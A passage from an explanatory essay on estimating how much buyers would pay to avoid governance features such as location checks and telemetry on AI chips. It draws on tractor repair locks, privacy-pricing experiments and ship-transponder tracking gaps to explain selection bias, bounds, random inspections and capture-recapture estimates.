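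The lock's coefficient would be just as easy to misread, because emission equipment arrived in many of the same years. American limits on tractor exhaust began in 1996 and tightened in stages, according to the University of Nebraska-Lincoln's *Diesel Tractor Fuel Efficiency and Exhaust Emissions Standards* (2023). Many newer engines also need diesel exhaust fluid, which helps clean the exhaust, but many owners consider it expensive and unreliable. Greg Peterson, founder of Machinery Pete, says good machines built before these systems stand out to buyers "like a neon sign", according to AgWeb's *$280,000? 18-Year-Old Semi Sells for Record Price*.

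Suppose a lock lowers a tractor's price by 5%, and emission equipment lowers it by 12%. Among tractors of the same age, hours and power, 80% of the locked ones have emission equipment, compared with 10% of the unlocked ones. If the researcher leaves emission equipment out of the regression, the lock's estimated effect will also include 70% (80% minus 10%) of the equipment's 12% effect. The lock will then appear to lower the price by about 13% instead of 5%.

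The record prices for the 8210 suggest that this problem is real. The tractor is too old to need DEF, but it belongs to Deere's 8000 series. *John Deere's $99 Million Repair Settlement Covers Owners Who Paid Deere Dealers* (Victoria, 2026) lists that series among the machines in the settlement with farmers. The settlement covers equipment that depends partly on electronic control units. A buyer who mainly wanted to avoid electronics would have had little reason to pay $133,250 for an 8210, though its electronics may be simpler than a new tractor's.

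Newer tractors are also more complicated mechanically, so some buyers might avoid them even if Deere gave away its software. Peterson says new tractor prices jumped by 15% to 25% from 2021 to 2023 and never came back down. This pushed farmers towards used machines. Iowa Public Radio's *Squeezed by a tough economy, many farmers are relying on decades-old machinery* (2026) reports that tractor sales have fallen by 20% in a year while farm incomes are weak. If the extra demand for used machines goes mostly to old, unlocked tractors, it will appear in the regression as an effect of the lock.

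An article in Precision Farming Dealer argues that farmers buy old tractors mainly because the machines can still do many farm jobs. It also mentions nostalgia among older farmers who can finally afford the tractors they wanted when young. Both are plausible explanations that don't involve locks.

### Comparisons that would work better

Adding emission equipment to the regression would help only if the data contained enough tractors with a lock and no emission equipment, or the reverse. Finding a change that affected only the lock would be better.

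The Deere settlement may be such a change. It makes locked Deere tractors easier to repair without altering their engines or the price of new ones. A researcher could compare their resale prices before and after July 2026 with those of similar tractors from other makers. If Deere prices rose by 6% and the others by 2%, the difference of four percentage points would be an estimate of what access to the repair tools is worth. This estimate might be too low, because some buyers probably began to expect a settlement when the FTC sued in 2025.

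A researcher could measure the effect of emission equipment separately by comparing tractors of the same model with and without it. Some owners have removed theirs, which US law has generally forbidden. Peterson says sellers used to keep quiet about this but now advertise it because it raises the price. Part of that increase may still be due to the lock, because a tractor without emission equipment also avoids emissions faults. Such a fault can put a Deere tractor into a restricted "limp mode", and restarting the tractor is one of the functions that the settlement would open to farmers.

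### Choice experiments

A researcher can run a choice experiment instead of looking at past sales. Each buyer is shown a series of pairs of hypothetical products and picks one from each pair. In one pair, the chip with a location check might be 10% cheaper, and in the next, the chips might also differ in speed or memory. Because the researcher decides which features go together, the location check doesn't always come with a slower or newer chip.

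The usual analysis assumes that a chip's value to the buyer is

*U = b₁F + b₂P + other features*

*F* is 1 if the chip has the governance feature and 0 if it doesn't, and *P* is its price as a percentage of the ordinary price. The researcher finds the values of *b₁* and *b₂* that best fit the buyers' choices. Willingness to pay for the feature is the feature coefficient divided by the price coefficient, with the sign reversed.

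Suppose *b₁* is −0.6 and *b₂* is −0.04. Then

*−b₁ / b₂ = −(−0.6) / (−0.04) = −15*

The negative answer means buyers would pay 15% of the price to avoid the feature. A 15% discount would exactly offset the feature, because 15 × 0.04 = 0.6. In the most common version of the model, about 35% of buyers would choose the governed chip if both chips cost the same, and half would choose it with the discount.

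A choice experiment could test whether most lawful buyers dislike offline licences more than location checks or workload metering. It should report results for different kinds of buyer as well as the average. An average of 15% could mean that every buyer would pay 15% to avoid a feature, or that a quarter would pay 60% and the rest nothing, and the two markets would respond very differently to a mandate.

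The main weakness is that the buyers don't have to pay for what they choose. The smart-gun surveys also showed how much the wording of a question can affect the answers. With chips, the result may also depend on who answers, because a company's engineers might care about shutdowns while its lawyers worry about disclosure.

### Auctions and the price of privacy

People have a stronger reason to answer accurately if their answer can cost them money. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, the best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you. Economists call this kind of method incentive-compatible.

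The economists Becker, DeGroot and Marschak proposed a version in 1964 that works with a single buyer. Suppose a company gets a free week on a cluster with a workload meter, and states the most it would pay to switch to an identical cluster without one. The researcher then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than the company's answer, the company pays that price and switches. Otherwise it keeps the metered cluster.

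A company that values avoiding the meter at $400 does best to say $400. If it says $600 and the researcher draws $500, it has to pay $500 for something it values at $400. If it says $200 and the researcher draws $300, it misses the chance to get the same thing for $300.

In *Unwillingness to Pay for Privacy* (2012), Beresford, Kübler and Preibusch let people spend real money on a DVD from one of two online shops, one of which asked for more sensitive personal data. When that shop was one euro cheaper, almost all the buyers chose it, although most participants said they cared about data protection. A survey that only asked people about their concerns would have greatly overestimated what they would pay for privacy.

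The amount buyers will pay to avoid a feature also depends on whether they start with it. In *What Is Privacy Worth?*, Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013) gave shoppers either an anonymous $10 gift card or a $12 card that would link their purchases to their names, then offered to swap it for the other. About 52% of those given the anonymous card kept it, but only about 10% of those given the $12 card gave up $2 for anonymity. If companies behave similarly, they will look much more averse to a feature when Nvidia pays them to switch it on than when they have to pay to have it removed. Companies are probably more consistent than shoppers, because a purchase of 10,000 chips gets far more attention than a gift card.

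### Measuring aversion in the chip market

No published study appears to have used any of these methods to estimate what buyers would pay to avoid governance features on AI chips. Researchers could try several of them, but each would measure something slightly different.

A researcher could compare what a cloud provider charges to rent the same chip with and without attestation, in the same region and on the same contract terms. But tenants may want attestation, because it can show them that the provider hasn't altered the software. If attested chips rent for 2% more, tenants could be paying 5% more for the security and 3% less because they dislike the disclosure. The two prices may also be the same even if some tenants strongly dislike the feature. If a provider can switch it off for free, competition will stop it from charging those tenants extra.

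**Opt-in rates.** Nvidia could offer randomly chosen operators different discounts for installing Fleet Intelligence. Suppose 20% install it with no discount, 55% with a 2% discount and 80% with a 10% discount. More than half the operators would have an aversion cost of 2% or less, and a fifth would have one above 10%. The trial would have to exclude the foreign neoclouds that Nvidia already requires to use the tool. The measured aversion would also include ordinary inconvenience, which was a serious problem in the car insurer's monitoring programme. Nvidia should pay the discount per reporting chip rather than per enrolled company, so that operators can't collect it while leaving some servers out.

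A public programme that supplies chips to universities and start-ups could ask each applicant for the smallest discount at which it would accept metering. Suppose there are three places and the applicants ask for 2%, 3%, 6%, 15% and 20%. The three lowest bidders win, and each gets a discount equal to the lowest losing bid, which is 15%. The applicant who asked for 6% has no reason to ask for more, since a higher winning bid wouldn't increase its discount and a bid above 15% would lose. The method works less well if applicants agree on their bids in advance, or if one company wants most of the places.

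If the Chip Security Act passes, some H200s will leave the factory just before exported chips must have a security mechanism, and others just after. Suppose the earlier chips resell for 3% more than the later ones in Malaysia. In the United States, where neither group needs the mechanism, the earlier chips resell for 1% less because they are older. The difference of four percentage points would be an estimate of what Malaysian buyers pay to avoid the mechanism.

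The resale comparison has a legal problem, however, because the June text also covers transfers within a foreign country. Reselling an older chip that lacks a mechanism in Malaysia might be illegal, and that risk would lower its price. Prices also depend on the seller. Pearson and colleagues found that tractors sold at a farmer's retirement auction fetched about $16,000 more than those sold on consignment (through an agent), perhaps because buyers knew more about their history. A chip from a well-known data centre could likewise sell for more than the same chip from an unknown dealer.

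Even a good resale comparison would show only what the last buyer of an ungoverned chip was willing to pay. In the invented market, buyers had an aversion cost of 60% on two units, 15% on eight and 2% on 90. If only two ungoverned units were for sale, their premium could be anywhere from 15% to 60%. With ten for sale, it would be between 2% and 15%, although nobody's opinion of the feature had changed. Researchers therefore couldn't interpret the price without knowing how many ungoverned chips were for sale. Grey-market prices for smuggled chips are even harder to interpret because they also include a premium for getting a banned chip at all.

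### The buyers who don't answer

A buyer who plans to evade location checks has good reasons not to answer a survey about them. A front company set up last month may not be on the researcher's list, and if it is, it probably won't reply. If it does reply, its safest option is to give the same answer as a legitimate buyer, such as a bank.

Suppose the two evasion-minded units in the invented market don't take part in the survey. The average aversion cost then falls only from 4.2% to about 3.1%. But if the cost of leaving is 30%, the survey results would imply that nobody leaves and that governed chips cover all the risk, when they would really cover about 20%. Surveying more buyers of the same kinds wouldn't help, because the sample would still exclude the evasion-minded ones.

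Lawful companies may bias the results in the other direction. A cloud provider that opposes a mandate could exaggerate its dislike of the feature, hoping that Congress will read the survey. The results might then appear to show advantageous selection, with banks and cloud providers objecting most and dangerous buyers hardly minding, even if the real pattern were the opposite.

Methods that use real money don't fully solve this problem. A smuggler who expects to fool the location check would accept it for a very small discount. Resale prices can reflect demand from unidentified buyers intent on evasion, but they mix it with everyone else's.

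Researchers could at least find out how much of the market they had missed by comparing the chips that respondents own with the makers' sales records. If respondents owned 90% of the chips sold in Malaysia, the missing 10% might include every buyer there who is intent on evasion. A careful study would then report how its prediction changed if the missing buyers would pay 5%, 30% or 60% more to avoid the feature, instead of assuming they were like the buyers who answered.

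## Ship transponders and the gaps in tracking data

A buyer who won't answer a survey probably won't send in location data either, so a regulator who relies on reports from governed chips has the same gaps in the data as a survey researcher. Ship tracking shows how large these gaps can be. Most big ships broadcast their identity, position and speed by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which exists mainly to prevent collisions. Satellites also pick up the signals, which outsiders use to look for illegal fishing and sanctions-breaking. But a captain can switch the transponder off, and many fishing boats never carry one.

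The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations' shipping agency, requires AIS on ships of at least 300 gross tonnage on international voyages, cargo ships of at least 500 gross tonnage on domestic voyages, and all passenger ships. A country can exempt some ships that fly its flag, according to the IMO's *AIS transponders*. The international rule also excludes fishing vessels, as *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar* (Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues, 2022) points out, although some countries have their own rules.

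### Two ways to count silent ships

Radar satellites can detect ships at night and through cloud, whether or not they broadcast. Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024), in *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, used radar images from 2017 to 2021 that covered more than 15% of the ocean, mostly near coasts, where over three-quarters of industrial activity takes place. One neural network detected the ships and estimated their length. Another predicted whether each ship was fishing, based on its length and on surroundings such as water depth and distance to port. The researchers compared 23.1 million detections with 53 billion AIS positions, and counted a ship as "not publicly tracked" if no broadcast matched it.

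By this measure, 72% to 76% of industrial fishing vessels were untracked, compared with 21% to 30% of other vessels, such as tankers and cargo ships. The fishing figure is probably too low, because radar misses most boats shorter than 15 metres. The figure for other vessels may be too high, because most of the untracked ones were in parts of Asia where satellites receive AIS signals poorly, so some may have been broadcasting.

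In *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022) searched 3.7 billion AIS messages that fishing vessels sent between 2017 and 2019 for gaps that looked deliberate. Crowded radio channels or poor equipment can also cause gaps, as *Detecting suspicious activities at sea* (Ford, Peel and colleagues, 2018) explains, so Welch and her colleagues kept only gaps of at least 12 hours, more than 50 nautical miles from shore, in areas with good satellite reception. They also required the ship to have sent at least 14 positions in the 12 hours before it went silent.

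Researchers found 55,368 suspected cases of vessels deliberately switching off their transponders, which hid between 3.2% and 6.0% of the vessels' time at sea. The lower figure counts no more than two weeks of any one gap. In a test on labelled examples, 86% of the gaps that the method flagged were deliberate. At that rate, about 7,750 of the suspected cases would be false alarms.

### How both figures can be right

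Paolo and colleagues counted every ship that radar could detect, while Welch and colleagues counted only ships that had AIS transponders. Suppose a fleet has 100 fishing boats, of which 26 carry transponders and switch them off 5% of the time. A researcher who studied only the broadcasts would conclude that 5% of activity was hidden. Radar would show that about 75% was hidden, because at any moment the 74 boats without transponders and one or two of the others would not be broadcasting.

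The two studies also covered different waters. Paolo and colleagues note that 60% to 90% of fishing vessels far from shore use AIS, compared with about 25% overall. Many gaps aren't deliberate. *Unseen overlap between fishing vessels and top predators in the northeast Pacific* attributes only 11% to 16% of unseen fishing activity to captains who switched off their transponders, and most of the rest to technical problems such as poor satellite coverage.

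A chip regulator could also confuse the share of enrolled chips that stop reporting with the share of all chips that don't report. If 5% of the chips enrolled in Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence stopped reporting, the regulator would learn nothing from that about the roughly 99% of Nvidia's chips that were never enrolled.

Uneven reporting can also distort comparisons between places. From AIS alone, Europe and Asia seem to have about the same amount of industrial fishing, but radar shows that Asia has 70% of the world's total. A map of AI chips based on telemetry could likewise exaggerate the share in countries whose operators enrol willingly.

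### Why honest ships go silent

In 2026, ships crossing the Strait of Hormuz risked attack by Iran. Of 73 ships bound for India between 1 May and 25 June, 45 crossed without broadcasting their positions, probably to make themselves harder to target, according to NDTV's *Majority Of India-Bound Ships 'Go Dark' In Hormuz Amid Iran Threat*. International Maritime Organization guidance lets a captain switch off the ship's transponder, known as AIS, if broadcasting would endanger the ship.

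Smugglers also had reasons to go silent there. Cyprus Mail's *More than half of Hormuz tanker routes remain a mystery* (2026) reports that 63 of 102 tanker crossings after 14 July were silent. A data company linked 57 of the 102 to sanctioned fleets, hidden owners or a "ghost fleet". Even if all 57 were silent, the other six silent crossings were by ships with named, transparent owners, and the number could be as high as 45.

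Fishing crews also switch off their transponders to hide good fishing grounds from competitors. Welch and colleagues think this probably explains a cluster of switch-offs near Alaska, where American trawlers must report to the authorities through a separate system that rivals can't receive. Tuna boats switched off their transponders more often near areas with many pirate attacks.

Other patterns look more suspicious. Switch-offs were common near the edges of foreign countries' waters and where refrigerated cargo ships were waiting, possibly to take on illegal catches. But a secret meeting can be lawful. One fishing boat met a cargo ship with its main transponder off, and a second transponder on its fishing gear revealed the meeting. Both ships had permission to transfer fish there.

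Some evidence suggests that rule-breakers are less likely to broadcast. Kroodsma and colleagues report that only a handful of the few hundred vessels on an illegal-fishing list broadcast AIS in 2020 and 2021. They also cite a review of about 200 vessels with reported forced labour, about a quarter of which broadcast. The second figure is hard to interpret because a quarter is also the average for industrial fishing vessels. It would be low for vessels that worked far out at sea but ordinary for vessels near the coast.

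Tracking data can also mislead because the untracked share of vessels can rise while the number of untracked vessels falls. *Global patterns and drivers of untracked industrial fishing* (2025) found that 67% of the fishing vessels detected in coastal protected areas were untracked, and 80% in the areas with the strictest rules. But *Little-to-no industrial fishing occurs in fully and highly protected marine areas* (2025) found only one vessel per 20,000 square kilometres in such areas, a ninth of the density in unprotected national waters. Suppose an area has 33 tracked vessels and 67 untracked ones, and a ban drives away 23 tracked vessels and 27 untracked ones. The untracked share rises to 80%, although there are fewer untracked vessels than before. A higher share therefore doesn't mean that strict rules attract untracked vessels. A regulator could see a similar rise in the untracked share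 of AI chips if a new rule mostly discouraged law-abiding buyers.

### When chips are silent because of what they are doing

Gaps in data do little harm if they are unrelated to what the data measure. If a storm cuts off a random tenth of data centres, a regulator can still learn about all of them from the rest. But a smuggled chip may be sending no data because it is in Shenzhen, which is what the regulator wants to find out. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random".

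Hilotin (2026) reports in *Mid-East oil producers continue exporting on tankers* that producers kept exporting oil through the Strait of Hormuz on tankers with their transponders off. Anyone who counted only the tankers that were broadcasting would have thought that exports had collapsed.

If leaving is easy enough in the hypothetical market of 100 units, all the reluctant and evasion-minded buyers go, and only the 90 ordinary units still send telemetry. That telemetry correctly shows that 0.1% of those units are in dangerous use. But the average for the whole market is about 0.5%, because the ten units that send no telemetry have an average risk of about 4%. A regulator who applied the 0.1% to every chip would underestimate the danger by a factor of five.

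### Why more telemetry doesn't help

Suppose the market has a million units in the same proportions, so that 900,000 report. From a sample of 9,000 reporting units, the regulator might estimate the risk at 0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.03% to 0.17%. With 90,000 units, the interval would shrink to about 0.08% to 0.12%. The true figure of 0.5% is outside both intervals, so the larger sample only makes the regulator more confident in a wrong estimate. Switching from daily to hourly reports would have the same defect.

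In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues found this in surveys about COVID-19 vaccines. According to Jesus College, Oxford, a survey on Facebook with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated the share of vaccinated American adults by 17 percentage points in May 2021. A Census Bureau survey with 75,000 responses overestimated it by 14 points.

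Researchers often try to correct a survey by giving more weight to groups that rarely answer, but this may not be enough. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that in India, a weighted survey with about 25,000 responses had an average error of 37%, while one a tenth of the size, with a more carefully designed sample, had an average error of 14%. A chip regulator could give extra weight to the chips that report from Malaysia, but that would help only if the chips there that don't report were being used for similar work.

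*Missing data as data* gives a formula for how large a random sample would have to be to match the accuracy of a big but unrepresentative one. It is approximately

*n = f / ((1 − f) × ρ²)*

Here *f* is the share of the population in the data, and *ρ* is the correlation between being in the data and what the researcher is measuring. In the invented market, *f* is 0.9 and the correlation between reporting and dangerous use is about −0.17, which gives *n* of about 310. Telemetry from 900,000 units would therefore estimate the average risk no more accurately than inspections of about 310 units chosen at random from the whole market. Those inspections would find only one or two dangerous uses, so their estimate would also be crude, but it wouldn't be consistently too low.

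### The best and worst cases

A regulator who knows nothing about the silent units can still work out limits on the average risk for the whole market. If none of the ten silent units is in dangerous use, the average risk is 90% of 0.1%, or 0.09%. If all ten are, it is 10.09%.

The gap between these limits equals the share of units that don't report. If 98 units reported instead of 90, the range would be about 0.1% to 2.1%. If only 1% reported, which is roughly the coverage of Fleet Intelligence, the range would be almost zero to 99%.

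The regulator can narrow the range by making assumptions about the silent units. If it assumes that no more than 20% of them are in dangerous use, the upper limit in the first example falls from about 10% to 2.1%. But the narrower range is only as reliable as the reason for assuming 20%, so getting better evidence about the silent units would be safer than relying on an assumption.

### Counting chips and finding the buildings

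The regulator can use these limits only if it knows how many units are silent. It could count the chips made and sold, then subtract the ones that report. Some of the difference would be chips that had broken or were still in boxes. If three of the ten silent units were scrap, the upper limit would fall from about 10% to 7.3%.

Kroodsma and colleagues also compared AIS data with official lists of boats allowed to fish for tuna in the Indian Ocean. About 39% of the listed boats from the Seychelles and 38% of those from Taiwan didn't appear in AIS. The researchers warn that a listed boat may not have been at sea in the area. A sales record has the same weakness, because it shows that a chip exists but not that anyone is using it.

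Electricity use could help a regulator find chips that are running but not reporting. Suppose each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling. A data centre that draws 15 megawatts could then hold about 10,000 chips. If only 6,000 report, the regulator has a reason to ask about the other 4,000. They may be older chips that the rules don't cover, or the operator's cooling may be inefficient.

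Satellite images can reveal large undeclared data centres by showing new buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, but they can't show which chips are inside. Small clusters would also be easy to miss, as small boats are. In Kroodsma and colleagues' radar images, the detection rate was over 90% for 60-metre ships and about 20% for 20-metre ships. A cluster of 64 chips would need about 96 kilowatts, which might not stand out in the power use of a factory or university.

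Researchers who know the detection rate can correct for the vessels that images miss. If radar detects only 20% of boats of a given size, each one detected represents about five. Kroodsma and colleagues estimated detection rates from ships that were broadcasting and applied them to silent ones. In the Indian Ocean, they used 88 detections of silent vessels to estimate that 172 were present, give or take 30.

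This method assumes that a silent boat is as visible to radar as a broadcasting boat of the same length. That seems reasonable, since a boat can't easily hide from radar. The equivalent assumption would be worse for chips, because inspectors who learned to recognise AI clusters from undisguised data centres would overestimate their chances of finding a disguised cluster.

### Random inspections

Random inspections would address the bias most directly, provided that inspectors choose from all chips sold and not only those that report. In the market of a million units, 100,000 are silent, and telemetry from the other 900,000 is not enough to estimate the risk among the silent ones. If inspectors visited 1,000 silent units at random, they could expect to find about 41 in dangerous use. They would then estimate the risk among silent units at between 2.9% and 5.3%, and the average for the whole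 market at between 0.38% and 0.62%.

The result depends on the units that inspectors can't find or whose owners won't let them in. Suppose there are 100 of these among the 1,000, and they include every dangerous one. The inspectors would find nothing wrong in the other 900 and could conclude only that between 0% and 10% of silent units were dangerous. Ignoring sampling error, that would put the market average between about 0.09% and 1.09%. This range is still much narrower than the one from telemetry alone, but treating the 100 uninspected units as harmless would repeat the original mistake.

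### Estimates from overlapping lists

A regulator can also estimate the number of hidden clusters by comparing two incomplete lists. Suppose informants identify 40 clusters, electricity records identify 30, and 12 are on both lists. The informants found 12 of the 30 in the electricity records, or 40%. If they found 40% of all clusters, the total is 100. In general, with *A* clusters on the first list, *B* on the second and *M* on both, the estimate is

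*N = A × B / M*

The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't affect a cluster's chance of being on the other. This assumption would probably fail for evaders, because someone careful enough to avoid informants may also disguise the cluster's electricity use. Suppose that 50 of the 100 clusters belong to careful owners and never appear on either list. Of the other 50, informants find 40 and electricity records reveal 30. The expected overlap is 24, so the formula gives a total of 50, which leaves out all the clusters with careful owners.

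The ship data contain a milder version of this error. In Kroodsma and colleagues' images from both oceans, there should have been 529 broadcasting ships, counting each appearance separately. Radar detected 493 ships, of which 391 matched a broadcast. The simple formula gives a total of 667 ships, 138 of them silent. After allowing for ship length, the researchers estimated about 191 silent ships. The formula's estimate is too low because small boats are both less likely to broadcast and harder to see on radar.

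The estimate could also be too high if informants worked only in Malaysia and the electricity records came mostly from Thailand, because few clusters would then be on both lists. A third list might show that two lists were related, but adding more lists would not reveal an owner who avoided all of them.

### What telemetry can still do

Telemetry from cooperative buyers is a poor measure of average risk, but it can clear those buyers of particular suspicions. If a reliable location report places a chip in Malaysia, the chip hasn't gone to Shenzhen, and the regulator doesn't need to send anyone to look for it. But telemetry can rule out only the violations it measures. A chip's location doesn't reveal whether a prohibited customer is renting it, just as a tanker's position doesn't reveal who owns the oil.

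Ruling out most of the chips on the market makes the rest easier to search. In the invented example, an inspector who visited only chips that didn't report would find about eight times as many dangerous uses per visit as one who chose from all chips. Radar analysts use AIS similarly. In Kroodsma and colleagues' images, matching ships to AIS broadcasts left 102 of the 493 unmatched. Inspectors would still have to visit some reporting chips, because otherwise an evader who learned to fake the reports would avoid inspection.

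Telemetry can also show when a chip has stopped reporting. The crew of the fishing vessel *Oyang 77* switched off its AIS transponder nine times beside Argentina's waters before the coast guard caught the ship and charged it with fishing there illegally. For chips, the regulator could compare one that stops reporting with the others in its data centre. If they all stop at once, the network has probably failed, but if 200 out of 2,000 stop while the rest keep reporting, someone may have moved them.

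Most such gaps would probably be accidental, so even a good detection method would raise many false alarms. Welch and colleagues' method wrongly flagged 3.72% of the accidental gaps it was tested on. Suppose chips had 10,000 gaps a year, of which 100 were deliberate. A method with the same error rate would flag about 370 accidental gaps, and even if it caught all 100 deliberate ones, nearly four out of five alarms would be false. That might be acceptable if an alarm led to a phone call or a visit, but it would be much harder to justify if the chips shut down automatically.
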